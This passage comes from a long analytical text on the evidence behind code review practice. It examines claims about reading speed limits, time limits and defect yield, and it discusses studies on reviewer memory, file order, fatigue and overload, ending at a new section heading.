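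Other figures that seem to support the limit are harder to interpret. Mariotto and colleagues (2025) studied 212,687 pull requests in 82 open-source projects and, according to a textbook account of their work, 66 to 75 percent of detected defects were in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. That share depends on how much of the code arrived in changes of that size, so it doesn't show that reviewers catch a larger proportion of the defects in them. Reviewers may also find more defects in a large change while covering it less thoroughly. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) points out that in one of the two projects Beller and colleagues studied, tasks that altered more code received more corrections during review. Two corrections in a 100-line change and six in a 600-line change would fit that result, even though the larger change received half as many corrections per line.

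Splitting a large change doesn't by itself make reviewers read more slowly. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each of five 200-line changes still reads 1,000 lines an hour. Splitting helps if the pieces together get more time than the whole would have, or if each piece is easier to understand alone.

### Where the 60 to 90 minutes come from

In the AgileConnection article, Cohen argues that if nobody should review more than 400 lines at once, or faster than 400 lines an hour, then nobody should review for more than an hour. This does not follow, because 400 lines an hour is a maximum speed, so an hour is the shortest time in which someone should review 400 lines. Someone who reads them at 200 lines an hour takes two hours and breaks neither limit.

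Cohen adds that his own evidence and many other studies support the limit. The book says that detection rates "plummet" after 60 to 90 minutes, but this is hard to reconcile with its finding of a constant hourly rate in all reviews, unless hardly any of them lasted that long. When Cohen wrote about the subject again in a chapter of *Making Software*, edited by Oram and Wilson (2010), he relied on outside research. His graph, credited to a 2000 paper by Alastair Dunsmore, shows reviewers finding about one defect every ten minutes until the rate drops suddenly at around an hour.

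For his doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, Dunsmore (2002) gave 69 third-year students about 200 lines of Java containing 14 planted defects. Each student worked alone for up to 90 minutes. Of the three groups of 23, one answered a checklist of questions about the code, another wrote a short specification of each part, and the third traced how the program would handle particular requests. Dunsmore then plotted the average number of defects found so far against time.

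Only the checklist group's curve bent sharply after 60 minutes. The curve for the group writing specifications levelled off towards the end, while the students tracing requests may still have been finding defects when time ran out. Dunsmore suggested that the checklist group's curve bent because many of its members had finished early, which would explain the bend without tiredness. The group took 72 minutes on average, and students who had handed in their work added no more defects to the curve.

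There were also fewer defects left to find. The checklist group found an average of 7.3 of the 14, so about half remained at the end. Under the search model, where each remaining defect is equally easy to notice, a student who was still as attentive as at the start would by then be finding new ones at about half the original rate. The real slowdown was probably greater, because the defects left over tend to be the hard ones. There was one defect that nobody in any group found. Reviewers may well tire within an hour, but this graph can't separate tiredness from early finishing or from running out of easy defects.

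People who repeated the result made it sound stronger. RhodeCode's *Code Review*, a guide from another maker of review tools, says that "in no case is a defect discovered after 90 minutes". If that refers to Dunsmore's experiment, as the guide's description of the checklist curve suggests, nobody found a defect after 90 minutes because he stopped everyone at that point.

### The promised yield of 70 to 90 percent

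Smart Bear tells customers that a review of 200 to 400 lines, spread over no more than 60 to 90 minutes, should find 70 to 90 percent of the defects present. The white paper gives no source for this figure. The sampled Cisco discussions can't support it, because they show only the defects that reviewers found. Fagan's 82 percent for Aetna falls within the range, but it came from two formal inspections combined.

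Other estimates are lower. Koopman writes in *peer review spreadsheet* (2013) that, in his experience, finding roughly half the bugs in peer review is about right. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research on Mozilla in which 54 percent of reviews failed to identify bugs in changes that were then approved. This figure doesn't translate into a yield because it counts reviews rather than defects, so a review that catches nine defects out of ten is still counted as a failure.

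Dunsmore could calculate the actual yield because he knew how many defects he had planted. His students stayed within all of Smart Bear's outer limits, reading about 200 lines at roughly 150 to 170 lines an hour in under 90 minutes. The checklist group found 52 percent of the defects, the group writing specifications 44 percent and the group tracing requests 41 percent. The students were new to code inspection, and eight of the 14 defects required understanding code elsewhere in the program, so experienced reviewers might do considerably better on ordinary changes.

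## Whether slow reading itself improves detection

Dunsmore gave all his students the same 90 minutes, and the inspectors at Aetna, Bell Labs, Lockheed Martin and Cisco largely set their own pace. Even if the slower reviews at these companies found more defects, that doesn't show that a fast reviewer would find more by slowing down.

### Other reasons why slow reviews find more

An experienced reviewer may read slowly because she looks up every unfamiliar function. A colleague who is made to spend the same time on the code won't gain her experience or her habit of looking things up.

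Finding defects also lengthens a review, because reviewers have to write them up. Suppose two people each spend an hour reading the same 200 lines. One finds two of the ten defects and the other finds eight, and each defect takes five minutes to write up. Their recorded times are 70 and 100 minutes, or 171 and 120 lines an hour. The reviewer with the lower recorded rate found four times as many defects, although both read at the same speed.

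Difficult code can hide a real benefit of slow reading. Reviewers read it more slowly, and its defects are harder to see, so a slow review of difficult code may catch a smaller share of the defects than a quick review of simple code. A researcher who ignored difficulty might conclude that slow reading does not help.

### Engineers reviewing their own programs

Kemerer and Paulk tried to allow for differences between people. They used data from the Personal Software Process (PSP), a course in which software engineers write ten small programs and log their time and every defect they find. From the seventh program on, the engineers review their own designs, as well as their own code before compiling it. They also log the defects that compiling and testing reveal later, so a researcher can calculate what share of the known defects each review caught. That share can't be calculated from the Cisco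 records, which don't include a total of known defects.

Kemerer and Paulk's two data sets covered 371 and 246 programs. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. Review rate remained a significant factor after they controlled for developer ability and other features of how the developers worked.

Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, his doctoral dissertation, compares slow and fast reviews in data from the same course, separately for two programming languages:

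| Share of known defects found | 200 lines an hour or slower | Faster |
|---|---|---|
| Code reviews, C | 52% | 42% |
| Code reviews, C++ | 53% | 44% |
| Design reviews, C | 67% | 48% |
| Design reviews, C++ | 57% | 50% |

The difference for designs in C++ could easily be due to chance. The other three are statistically significant.

For code, the slower reviews found about ten percentage points more of the defects. But speed predicts very little about the result of any single review. The share of defects found ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with peaks at both ends and a standard deviation of about 30 points. Whether a reviewer kept to 200 lines an hour accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation between code reviews. Some of that variation arises because a program with few defects allows only a few possible scores. If it has two, a review can only score 0, 50 or 100 percent. Paulk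 also looked for a speed at which performance clearly changed and found "no clear-cut point", which fits the steady decline that the older inspection data suggested.

He then replaced the two speed groups with actual review time, and controlled for the programmer's ability, the size of the program and the time spent writing it. Each additional hour of review per thousand lines was associated with finding roughly 3 percentage points more of the defects in C programs, and 2 in C++ programs. Slowing from 400 to 200 lines an hour adds two and a half hours per thousand lines, so on these estimates the gain is between 5 and 8 percentage points.

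### What the statistics can and can't remove

Paulk measured ability by the density of defects that testing found in each person's first three programs. The course hadn't yet introduced reviews, so slow reviewing can't have affected the measure. In the code reviews, ability measured this way had no detectable effect on the share of defects found. That could mean that ability isn't distorting the result, or that Paulk measured the wrong ability, since someone who writes clean code may still be an impatient reviewer.

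Cruder measures, such as years of experience, highest degree and number of programming languages known, would have done worse, since none had a detectable effect on the quality of people's programs. A study that controls only for experience therefore probably fails to account for most of the differences between reviewers.

Kemerer and Paulk also used mixed models, which suit data where the same person appears several times. An ordinary regression treats four reviews by one engineer as if they came from four strangers. A simple mixed model adds a term for the person:

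share found = b₀ + s + b₁T + e

T is the review time per thousand lines, and b₁ is the gain from each additional hour. The average starting level, b₀, is the same for everyone, and s is how far a particular person tends to be above or below it. The last term, e, is whatever remains unexplained in a single review. Statisticians call b₀ and b₁ fixed effects and s a random effect, so a model with both is called a mixed-effects model.

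Suppose one engineer usually reads 150 lines an hour and finds 70 percent of the defects, while another usually reads 400 lines an hour and finds 40 percent. An ordinary regression attributes the whole gap to speed. A mixed model can attribute part of it to differences between the two people, and gives more weight to how each person's detection rate changes when they read faster or slower than usual.

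The usual form of the model assumes that s is unrelated to T, which is in doubt here. If good reviewers tend to read slowly, b₁ still includes some of the effect of their skill. The problem is worse when each person contributes few reviews, and a PSP engineer reviews at most four programs in the course. Comparing each review only with the same engineer's other reviews would be a stricter test, though four reviews provide little data for it.

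Paulk's own mixed models relate review time to the density of defects left for testing, using programs by 197 engineers in C and 108 in C++. In both languages, more time on code review was associated with fewer defects in testing. But the C engineers contributed 1,758 programs, about nine each, mostly from before the seventh assignment, so the result mixes the benefit of reviewing slowly with the benefit of reviewing at all. Practice may also have contributed, because Paulk estimated that test defects fell over the course for every engineer who completed it.

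The statistical analysis also can't correct for the fact that the engineers were reviewing their own code before compiling it. They knew what the code was supposed to do, which saves time, but an author who has misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again during review. Some of the defects were typing mistakes that a compiler finds in seconds, and slow reading may be better at catching those than flaws in the logic. The engineers had also learned the 200-line rule on the course, though most of them read faster. Those who kept to it may have been the sort of people who followed the other instructions too.

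### Two industrial projects

Paulk also had some data from working teams. On a pilot project with five programmers, slower reading was associated with finding a higher share of defects in three of four kinds of review. The exception was code inspection by the whole team, where the result depended almost entirely on whose module was inspected. The team found none of the known defects in two programmers' modules and all of them in another's. With only 13 of these inspections, Paulk couldn't separate the effect of the programmer from the effect of reading speed.

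A larger set of records came from a project that had maintained a high-reliability system for years and used Fagan-style inspections. Of 162 inspections of code with known defects, 31 went faster than the recommended 250 lines an hour. The fast inspections found 72 percent of the defects, and the others found 61 percent. The difference isn't statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if limiting speed improved detection.

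Paulk suggests that the project had so many other checks that a weakness in one hardly mattered. That might explain why fast inspections didn't harm the product, but not why they found at least as large a share of the defects as slow ones did. A simpler explanation is that the inspectors knew this system well and hurried only where the code was easy. If so, the records can't show what would have happened if they had also hurried through the harder code.

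### The randomised experiment at Lucent

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, avoided the problem of self-selection by drawing lots. The setting was Lucent Technologies, the successor to the part of AT&T that built the 5ESS telephone exchange. Six developers there were writing a compiler in C++, and five colleagues from other projects helped inspect it. Over 18 months they held 88 inspections of pieces of code that averaged about 300 lines. For each one, Siy drew the reviewers at random and also drew one of seven arrangements:

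| Separate teams | Reviewers per team | Author repairs defects before the second team starts | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | – | 26 |
| 1 | 4 | – | 13 |
| 2 | 1 | No | 18 |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | No | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 4 |

The numbers are uneven partly because this was a real product with a deadline. The researchers had promised to drop any arrangement that proved too slow or ineffective, and they dropped the one with a single reviewer and both of those with repairs.

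A lone reviewer found fewer defects per thousand lines than a team of two or four, but a team of four did no better than a team of two. Splitting four people into two pairs didn't help either. Repairing defects between the two inspections brought no reliable gain, and for pairs it raised the typical wait between request and meeting from 10 working days to 20, though the 20-day figure comes from only four inspections.

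The experiment bears on reading speed because four reviewers spend more person-hours on the same code than two. McCann's cost formula adds everyone's hours together, so by his measure a bigger team reads more slowly and should find more defects. At Lucent, the additional hours did not measurably improve detection. An hour from an additional reviewer may not have the same effect as another hour from someone who is already reading the code.

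This result is odd because individual reviewers in teams of four found about as many defects per line while preparing as those in teams of two, and reviewers rarely found the same defect. Four people should therefore have brought nearly twice as many defects to the meeting as two. Either the larger teams dismissed real defects in their meetings, which Porter and colleagues consider possible because those teams rejected more of the points raised, or the experiment was too small to detect the difference.

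The second explanation is quite plausible. In the researchers' simulations, as few as five inspections per arrangement could reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the share of defects found. But the simulated code contained 53 to 107 defects per thousand lines, whereas the real inspections found a median of 12. Smaller counts vary more relative to their size, so the real experiment was probably much less sensitive. Its early results also did not last. With 17 percent of the data collected, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1994), in a preliminary report with the same title, had found two teams of two to be the most effective arrangement.

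The experiment didn't randomly assign reading times. Reviewers prepared for as long as they liked, within the company's customary limits of 300 lines and two hours. The experiment is good evidence about how to organise an inspection but only indirect evidence about reading speed.

### How much depended on the people and the code

The number of defects found varied widely within every arrangement. To find out why, the same researchers built a statistical model, described in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997). The model accounts for about half the variation using only the size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to, and whether either of two particular reviewers was present.

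The model divides the variation it explains into amounts called sums of squares. The presence of those two reviewers accounts for 67 units and the size of the code for 60. The part of the compiler the code belonged to accounts for 44, but this figure also includes the influence of authors, since one developer wrote 17 of the 19 pieces that handled the symbol table. Team size, number of teams and repairs together account for less than 8.

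Two of the eleven reviewers thus mattered far more than anything the experimenters varied. This makes the worry about able reviewers serious, because if those two also read at an unusual pace, a simple comparison of fast and slow inspections would mostly measure their talent. The model doesn't show whether they did.

Porter and colleagues excluded preparation time from their model. Preparation time correlated only weakly with the number of defects found (0.26, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They also required a cause to come before its effect, and finding more defects itself makes preparation take longer. They could not tell how much of the time was effort and how much was a result of finding defects, so they judged it safer to leave it out. They point out that the same circularity affects advice to set a minimum preparation time for reviewers.

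### Preparation time at PRC-ON

Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues studied the question at another part of Lucent, the Product Realization Center for Optical Networking (PRC-ON) in Nuremberg. Their paper, *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (1999), uses the records of 340 reviews, of which 145 were of specifications, 94 of designs and 101 of code.

The model has three variables: document size, the reviewers' total preparation time and the number of defects found. Arrows run from size to time, from size to defects and from time to defects. Each arrow's coefficient is the expected change, in standard deviations, in the variable it points to when the variable it starts from rises by one standard deviation and the third stays the same. Laitenberger and colleagues took logarithms first, so the model allows for diminishing returns, where doubling the preparation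 time less than doubles the defects found.

| Type of review | Size to time | Time to defects | Size to defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Design | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Code | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.13 (not significant) |

Size can also have an indirect effect through preparation time. For code, this indirect effect is 0.29 × 0.56, or 0.16, which brings the total effect of size to 0.29, about half that of preparation time.

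For code, the number of defects found depended mainly on how long reviewers prepared and hardly at all on how much they had to cover in that time. So, as with the roughly constant hourly rate at Cisco, reviewers who cover more lines in the same time miss a larger share of the defects, unless the code is cleaner. Preparation time at PRC-ON rose only weakly with size, so reviewers generally read longer pieces faster.

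Total preparation time doesn't distinguish three people reading for two hours from two people reading for three. Laitenberger and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the time per reviewer, and the link remained. For code, that time alone accounted for 29 percent of the variation in defects found. This figure isn't comparable with Paulk's 2 percent, because Paulk predicted the share of defects found from a simple division into fast and slow, while the PRC-ON model predicts the number found, which also depends on how many there were to find.

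The weak point is that Laitenberger and colleagues' diagram has an arrow from time to defects but none from defects to time, even though they quote the call by Porter and colleagues to measure the influence in both directions. A model with the arrow reversed would reproduce the same correlations, so the data can't show which version is right. At PRC-ON, longer preparation may have uncovered more defects, code with more defects may have led reviewers to prepare longer, or both.

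### How strong the case is, and how to test it

Someone with one minute to review 400 lines would almost certainly find more defects with more time, because they can't find a fault in a line they haven't read. At the speeds that people argue about, roughly 100 to 500 lines an hour, a given reviewer would probably find more by slowing down, but this is unproven. Paulk's difference of about ten percentage points is a reasonable first guess for code. It could be too large if good reviewers happen to read slowly, or if writing up defects lengthened the reviews that found more of them, and too small if reviewers slowed down for difficult code.

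A direct test would randomly assign reviewers different reading times, say 20, 40 or 80 minutes for 200 lines. The reviewers would read code they hadn't written, containing a known set of planted defects. The experimenters would stop the clock while reviewers wrote up their findings. They would also have to compare reviewers by the time assigned, not the time used, because those who used all of their 80 minutes would tend to be the careful ones.

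Such an experiment would have to be larger than most of those described so far. If results varied between reviewers as much as in Paulk's data, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference would take roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30 ÷ 10)², or about 140 people for each reading time. Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the conventional values for a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Dunsmore had 23 students in each group, and Lucent's regular pool was 11 developers. Having each person review several pieces of code at different speeds, in random order, would reduce the number considerably, because each reviewer's results could then be compared with their own at other speeds.

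## Memory, attention and tiredness during a review

A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss a defect because they can't keep enough of the code in mind at once, or because they are too tired to notice an error on the line they are reading. In review records, both problems are easy to mistake for hurried reading, but they need different remedies.

### A defect split between two files

Suppose a chain of shops tracks its stock with a program. One file in a change defines an operation for moving goods from one place to another:

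```
move_stock(source, destination, amount):
    stock[source] = stock[source] - amount
    stock[destination] = stock[destination] + amount
```

This definition is correct. Three hundred lines further on, another file uses the operation:

```
# refill the shop from the warehouse
move_stock(shop, warehouse, 20)
```

This line also looks correct, because it uses the right operation, the right two places and a sensible number. But the definition puts the source first, so the program moves 20 items from the shop to the warehouse. Someone who saw only the second file couldn't tell that the order was wrong, because some widely used functions put the destination first, including the standard one for copying memory in C.

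To notice the mistake, the reviewer has to compare the order of the two places in the definition with their order in the call, while remembering which way the goods should go. She could check by rereading the definition, but she has no reason to do so from looking at the call, and she has read 300 lines about other things since. Researchers call this a delocalized defect, meaning one that is impossible or much harder to find without combining knowledge of several parts of the code. Dunsmore planted several of these defects in his students' code.

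The comparison takes place in working memory, which briefly holds the information a person is using. It has room for only a few items, but people can fit more in by combining several into one. A reviewer who often uses the stock operation may remember "from, to" as a single item, while a newcomer has to remember what each position means.

### What reviewers' eyes do

In *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement*, Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues recorded where five graduate students looked as they searched six C programs for defects. Each program had 12 to 23 lines and one defect. For about half of the variables, the students looked back at the declaration soon after reaching the first line that used the variable, probably to check its type. So even when a program fits on one screen, reviewers don't rely on memory alone. In a large change, looking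 back may mean scrolling through several files.

The students also tended to read through the whole program before concentrating on particular lines. They looked at 73 percent of the lines in the first 30 percent of the time. Uwano and colleagues called this first reading the scan, and measured it as the time a student took to read 80 percent of the lines. Students whose scan was shorter than 0.8 times the average took up to 2.5 times as long as average to find the defect, while those with longer scans found it faster than average. This is possibly because reviewers learn which lines to suspect from a careful first reading, and may get stuck on harmless ones if they skip it.

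Only 27 recordings were usable, and they came from just five students, so one or two who both skimmed and searched slowly could have produced the pattern. The students also knew that each program had exactly one defect, and the experiment measured how fast they found it, not what share of defects they would find in ordinary code. Sharif, Falcone and Maletic repeated the experiment in 2012 and, according to *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, also found that longer scanning was associated with faster detection. Reading the whole change once before examining details is probably a good habit, but there is little evidence for it.

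### Memory scores and distant defects

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested whether people with more working memory find more delocalized defects. Fifty developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed one small and two large changes to the text editor jEdit. The changes contained 22 defects, most of them planted, and six were delocalized. Afterwards, 45 developers took a memory test that required remembering sequences of three to seven letters while doing sums.

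Developers with higher memory scores tended to find more of the delocalized defects (Kendall's tau = 0.24, on a scale from −1 to 1). Ignoring ties, in about 62 of every 100 pairs of reviewers, the one with the higher memory score found more of these defects. For the other defects, the correlation was −0.01, so memory scores did not help predict who would find them.

Review time was more closely related to success than memory was. In Baum and colleagues' regression model, scoring ten points higher on the 50-point memory test was associated with finding about 0.9 more delocalized defects, as was reviewing for 40 more minutes. Reviewers may compensate for a limited memory by looking back more often. But the model has the same weakness as the PRC-ON model, because finding and describing defects also takes time.

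The test may have understated the role of memory. Half of the developers scored 45 or more out of 50, so it hardly distinguished between the best of them.

### Large changes and the order of their parts

Reviewers saw 31 lines in the small jEdit change, and 233 and 490 in the two large ones. They found 59 percent of the defects in the small change and 35 percent in the large ones. Because the changes contained different defects, Baum and colleagues also compared a single type, a call with its arguments in the wrong order. In the small change, 76 percent of reviewers found it. The 490-line change contained two such defects, and 32 to 40 percent of reviewers found each one, depending on the defect and on whether they reviewed that change before or after the other large one.

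Faster reading is at least as plausible an explanation for the drop in detection on the large change as memory overload. If the large change had overloaded people's memory, detection should have fallen most among developers with low memory scores, but there was no clear sign of this. On average, reviewers spent 8.5 minutes on the 31-line change and 24 minutes on the 490-line change, or roughly 220 and 1,230 lines an hour. The comparison is rough, since much of the large change was moved code and people were still getting used to the tool during the small review. Even so, lack of time per line could account for much of the drop.

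The same experiment tested whether a better order makes large changes easier to review. The theory was that a tool should put related parts next to each other and show information before the reviewer needs it, for example by showing a function's definition just before the call to it. Eighteen developers reviewed two large changes, one in a good order and one in a bad order, with the parts of each file kept together. They found a median of 8.7 defects an hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad one, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.11). Another 18 developers saw orders that could mix parts of different files. Their median was higher with the good order, but their mean was higher with the bad one.

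Baum and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 60 participants but had 50, split into three groups. Their experiment can't show whether the order in which code is presented matters. About half of the developers rated the change in the worse order as more complicated, while a quarter said the opposite.

### Files at the end of the list

Most review tools list the files in a change alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. Bacchelli (2022) reports that in one study, reviewers began with the first file shown in more than half of the reviews, and that almost 40 percent of moves between files were to the next file on the list.

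*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined whether later files get less attention. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects on GitHub, files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers controlled for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test. Because a file without comments may have had no problems, they also ran an experiment.

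In the experiment, 106 people reviewed a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long, without knowing that two of them contained a planted defect. One defect was a condition that wrongly denied a discount to customers at membership level 2. The other was a missing instruction, which made the program apply a second surcharge to deliveries to Britain. Fregnan and colleagues randomly chose which faulty file came first and which came last.

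| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount condition | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing instruction | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount defect is statistically significant, but the difference for the missing instruction could be due to chance. Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the discount defect were 64 percent lower when it was in the last file. Odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who didn't, which was 34/22 (1.55) for the first file and 18/32 (0.56) for the last. *Does Order Matter?* repeats the figure as if bugs in general were 64 percent more likely to be found in the first file, which confuses odds with probability and leaves out the missing instruction, for which the effect was unclear.

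The two faulty files didn't depend on each other, so reviewers didn't need to remember the first to find the defect in the last. They may have become less attentive as they went on. But they kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for only 6.1, although the two were almost the same length. They probably spent some of the extra time getting oriented, but hurried reading may have contributed to missed defects in the last file as much as fading attention did. Yet about three quarters of the reviewers said that the position of the defects had not affected whether they found them.

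In everyday projects, a file's position in a pull request is only weakly related to whether it will later need a repair. *Does Order Matter?* followed the files in 330,343 pull requests and counted how often the next change to a file was a bug fix. The share rose from 56.7 percent for files in first place to 61.5 percent for those in 30th. This measure is crude because it identifies bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in developers' messages, and it labels more than half of all files as faulty. Alphabetical order may also put different kinds of file at the top and the bottom, so even this small difference may not be due to reviewers' attention.

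The number of files had a clearer effect on comments. Each additional file in a change lowered any given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7 percent, and ten additional files lowered them by about 60 percent.

### Checklists

With a checklist, reviewers don't have to remember everything they should look for. In one test, 70 developers at an outsourcing company in India reviewed the same three changes to jEdit. One group worked without help, another had an 18-point checklist, and a third had a guided version, in which the tool led them through the same points for one class or method at a time.

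On the 233-line change, which had the most complicated logic, developers who used the plain checklist found more defects per minute and reported less mental strain than those without help. The checklist made no clear difference on the other two changes. The guided version seemed to help with the small change, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for stress, hours worked and reported mental strain. On the 490-line change, the guided version was associated with slightly worse results, and its users took about half an hour longer to finish the whole experiment.

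Most of these developers rarely reviewed code, and they found so few defects that the comparison is fragile. On average, they found 12.5 percent of the defects in the small change. In the 233-line change, they found 2.4 percent of the ten defects, or about one defect for every four developers. The researchers had also made sure that at least one point on the checklist related to each defect, an advantage that ordinary checklists lack.

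Making a review feel easier doesn't necessarily make it better. In the small change, developers who reported more mental strain found more defects, perhaps because they were trying harder. Experienced reviewers may also dislike being led through fixed steps. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed people recommended by others as great reviewers and describes their strategies as opportunistic.

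### Tiredness

People who watch for rare signals tend to miss more of them over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and to report each double step. They missed noticeably more after the first half-hour.

Mackworth's half-hour can't serve as a time limit for code review, even though defects, like the double steps in his test, are rare. A defect stays on the screen, so the reviewer can go back to it, while a double step is over in a moment. Reviewers also set their own pace and have to reason about what they see.

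None of the experiments on reviewers described so far has isolated such a decline. The bend in Dunsmore's curve, which Cohen used to support the limit of 60 to 90 minutes, could have come from students finishing early. The jEdit experiment offers a better test, because developers reviewed two large changes one after the other, in random order. On average, they found 3.7 defects in 30 minutes in the first review and 3.0 in 21 minutes in the second, or about 7.4 and 8.6 defects an hour. They found fewer defects the second time because they stopped sooner. They also noticed the swapped arguments about as often in the second review as in the first.

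The reviewers may have stopped sooner because they were tired, bored or more familiar with the code. The averages also leave out 13 people who gave up during the second large review and may have been the most tired.

Hours already worked are a poor guide to how well someone will review. In the jEdit experiment, neither hours worked nor how fit people felt was clearly linked to the number of defects they found. At the Indian company, more than half of the developers had already worked at least eight hours that day, and those who had worked longer did slightly better. This may be because the developers who programmed most often also tended to start the experiment later in the day; working late itself is unlikely to have helped.

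The nearest strong evidence concerns people writing code after a night without sleep. In *Need for Sleep*, Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues (2018) gave 45 computer science students 90 minutes to write a small program that turns English into Pig Latin, a children's word game. Twenty-three had stayed awake all night and 22 had slept. To check who was sleep-deprived, the researchers used a ten-minute test in which people press a button as soon as a symbol appears, and excluded eight students whose results had not clearly worsened since an earlier test.

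Programs by students who had slept passed an average of 29 percent of 13 hidden checks, compared with 14 percent for the remaining 15 students who had not, a difference of about two checks. Including the eight doubtful cases hardly changes the result. The students chose whether to stay awake, since the researchers couldn't ethically force anyone to, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although their grades were similar.

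This experiment measured writing code, not reviewing it. A sleepy reviewer might do worse, because reviewing gives less feedback than writing a program and running it, or better, because the program is already there to read. A whole night awake is also far more extreme than the end of a long day. Fucci and colleagues cite a study by Althoff and colleagues, which found that users of Microsoft products reacted at most 4 percent more slowly after a night of less than six hours' sleep.

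### Which remedy fits which cause

| Cause | Defects most likely to be missed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time per line | Any, wherever the reviewer skims | Allow more time, or give the reviewer fewer lines |
| Too much to hold in mind | Those that depend on distant pieces of code | Separate unrelated changes, show related code side by side, use a checklist |
| A tired reviewer | Probably more of them late in a long session or after a bad night | Take a break, continue another day or ask someone else |

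Memory, attention and tiredness need different remedies. A break doesn't help a reviewer who comes back and reads the change at three seconds a line. Splitting a change does little for a tired reviewer who goes through all the pieces in one sitting, and it can make a delocalized defect harder to find if the definition is in one piece and the call in another. More time helps with memory because the reviewer can look back, but opening the definition next to the call may achieve the same in a few seconds.

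These causes can also make each other worse. Tired people may skim, and people who have lost track of how the files fit together may give up and approve. To find its own problem, a team could examine the defects its reviewers missed. If most of them involve two distant pieces of code, the team could first try grouping related code better. If they are simple mistakes on single lines, the reviewers probably read too fast or were too tired, and recorded review times may show which. Neither grouping nor breaks will help much if reviewers hurry because many other changes are waiting.

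## What reviewers do when they have too many reviews

A reviewer whose queue grows faster than she can read it has five choices. She can let changes wait, read faster, read only part of the code, approve changes without reading them, or decline to review them. Each choice leaves a trace in the project's records, but so do quite innocent events:

| Choice | Trace in the records | What else leaves that trace |
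|---|---|---|
| Let changes wait | Long turnaround times, many open changes | A slow author or a long discussion |
| Read faster | Little time between opening a change and approving it | A simple change |
| Read selectively | Comments on some files only | Other files without problems |
| Approve without reading | Silent approval | A careful reader with nothing to add |
| Decline | A request passed on or never answered | A reviewer who doesn't know that code |

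Hurried reading is the hardest of these to detect, because many records show only the turnaround time.

### What happens when the load doubles

A calculation for a hypothetical reviewer illustrates the approximate downside of each choice. It uses the search model introduced earlier, in which a reviewer finds 50 percent of the defects at 200 lines an hour and 29 percent at 400.

A reviewer who has eight hours a week and reads 200 lines an hour covers 1,600 lines a week. At ten defects per thousand lines, this code contains 16 defects, of which she finds 8. Her load then doubles to 3,200 lines with 32 defects, but she still has only eight hours.

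| Response to the doubled load | Defects found | Defects missed | Defects still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything at 400 lines an hour | 9 | 23 | 0 |
| Read half at 200 and approve the rest unread | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| Read half at 200 and let the rest wait | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Read half at 200 and pass the rest to a colleague who has time | 16 | 16 | 0 |

If she reads everything at double speed, she misses about 23 defects instead of 8. Eight of the 15 additional misses would have occurred at the old speed too, because there is twice as much code. The other seven or so come from reading faster. Paulk's data suggest a smaller drop in the detection rate, of 5 to 8 percentage points between 200 and 400 lines an hour, which would put the total at about 18 missed defects.

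In this model, skimming everything is hardly better than reading half of it properly and approving the rest unread. Reading half is better if that half contains more than about 59 percent of the defects. A reviewer who can tell which changes are risky may therefore do less harm by skipping the others than by rushing through all of them.

Letting changes wait maintains the quality of each review, but the backlog grows by 1,600 lines a week. After ten weeks, the reviewer would need another ten weeks to clear it, even if no new changes arrived. Unless the load falls again, she will still have to make the same choice later.

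### Unanswered requests

In open-source projects, people often decline a review by not answering. *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (Ruangwan, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2018) examined 230,090 changes in four projects. At least one invited reviewer never commented or voted on 16 percent of changes at LibreOffice, 23 percent at OpenStack, 47 percent at Qt and 66 percent at Android. Usually someone else responded, but 44 percent of the LibreOffice changes with an unresponsive reviewer got no response from anyone invited.

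People with more unanswered review invitations were less likely to respond to a new one. At Qt, the odds of a response were 21 percent lower for someone with nine unanswered invitations than for someone with one, after allowing for other factors. At LibreOffice, the odds were 57 percent lower for someone with two than for someone with none. However, in three of the four projects, people who were already taking part in many open reviews were more likely to respond.

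A person's past response rate predicted whether they would answer a review invitation far better than either measure of workload did. At Android, the odds of responding were more than ten times as high for someone who had answered 89 percent of earlier invitations as for someone who had answered 41 percent. A large number of unanswered invitations may therefore partly reflect a reviewer's tendency to ignore them, regardless of workload.

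Ruangwan and colleagues also surveyed developers who had ignored more than a fifth of their review invitations. Of the 25 reviewers who replied, 19 said they hadn't responded to invitations because they didn't know the code, and 8 because they received too many. People who ignore review invitations may well ignore surveys too, and only about 8 percent of those contacted replied.

### Selective reading and silent approval

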